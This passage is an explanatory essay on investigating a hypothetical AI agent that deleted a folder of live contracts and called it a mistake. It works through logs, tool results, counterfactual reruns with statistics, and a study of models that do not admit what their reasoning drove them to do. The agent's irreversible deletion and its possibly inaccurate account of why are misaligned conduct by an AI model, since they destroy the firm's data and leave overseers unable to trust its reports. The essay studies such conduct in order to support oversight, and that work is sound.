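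To find out who deleted the folder, the investigator compares the agent's confession with the storage provider's logs, which the agent could not write to. If a scheduled clean-up job deleted the folder, the confession is false. If the command came from the agent's account and matches a tool call in the transcript, the investigator can say that the agent deleted the folder, but not yet why.

Tool results show what information an agent had, which helps an investigator judge whether its excuse could be true. Suppose an agent deleted a folder and says it believed the folder was temporary. If it had opened a file labelled "only copies, do not delete", the excuse is less believable, though the agent may have disregarded the label. If nothing it read suggested that the folder was temporary, the investigator can call the deletion careless whatever the agent believed. If the agent instead blamed a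 typing error, that would be very hard to believe if the transcript showed it listing the folder, measuring its size and then deleting it by the same name.

What the agent wrote before it acted can help show whether it made a mistake. If it wrote "These are the live contracts, but I need the space", that would be strong evidence against a mistake. If it wrote "This looks like a temporary copy", that would give the excuse some support, because the agent wrote it before anybody accused it. It wouldn't settle the matter, since Mythos 5 also wrote down a belief that turned out to have little effect on what it did. If the agent wrote nothing about the folder's contents, the investigator has learned very little.

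**Did the belief matter?** The investigator restarts the agent just before the deletion, on an isolated copy of the server, and adds one line to the last folder listing it read. The line belongs there because, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, the effect of a reminder can fade within a few turns. Here are two possible outcomes, with 100 reruns for each line:

| Line added to the listing | Deletions, outcome A | Deletions, outcome B |
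|---|---|---|
| A neutral remark about the date format | 58 | 58 |
| "These are the only copies of the contracts" | 4 | 55 |

Outcome A would support the excuse, because correcting the alleged belief nearly always prevented the deletion. Outcome B would count heavily against it. The difference of three percentage points has a standard error of about seven:

√(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07

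The belief could still have had a modest effect, but it was probably not the main reason. Before accepting outcome B, the investigator should check that the agent took in the new line. If the agent acknowledges in its reasoning that these are the only copies and deletes them anyway, the case against the excuse is strong. If it never mentions the line, the edit may not have changed its belief.

Another set of reruns could omit the 200-gigabyte target from the instructions. If deletions then fell from 58 to 10, the target would be a cause that the agent hadn't mentioned. Outcome A could still hold, because an agent under pressure to free space could also be wrong about what the folder contains.

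**What is the confession itself worth?** The Supreme Court left open in *Smith* that some admissions might be reliable enough to need no corroboration. With a model, the investigator can measure this. One test is to give copies of the agent a transcript in which the clean-up job deleted the folder, then ask why they deleted it. If 70 out of 100 confess, compared with 95 out of 100 when the agent really did it, the likelihood ratio of a confession is:

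0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.4

Another test is whether the agent would also call a deliberate deletion a mistake. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a motive into a model's reasoning, such as a dislike of humans that leads it to leave Einstein out of an answer. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected what models wrote, but they didn't admit it. The investigator could similarly insert "I need the space more than they need these files" into the reasoning of copies of the agent, let them delete the folder, and ask what happened. If the copies usually call that a mistake too, the agent's use of the word is almost no evidence that it made one.

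Follow-up questions and internal readings rank last as evidence. A contradiction or a sign of hidden doubt would be a reason to design another rerun, but would not be enough by itself to reject the excuse.

If the logs confirm the deletion and the reruns produce outcome A, the firm can say that the agent deleted the folder and that a wrong belief about its contents probably contributed. If the reruns produce outcome B, the firm can say the belief was probably not the main reason. But it can't say the agent lied, because an agent that didn't know why it deleted the folder might have given the same excuse.
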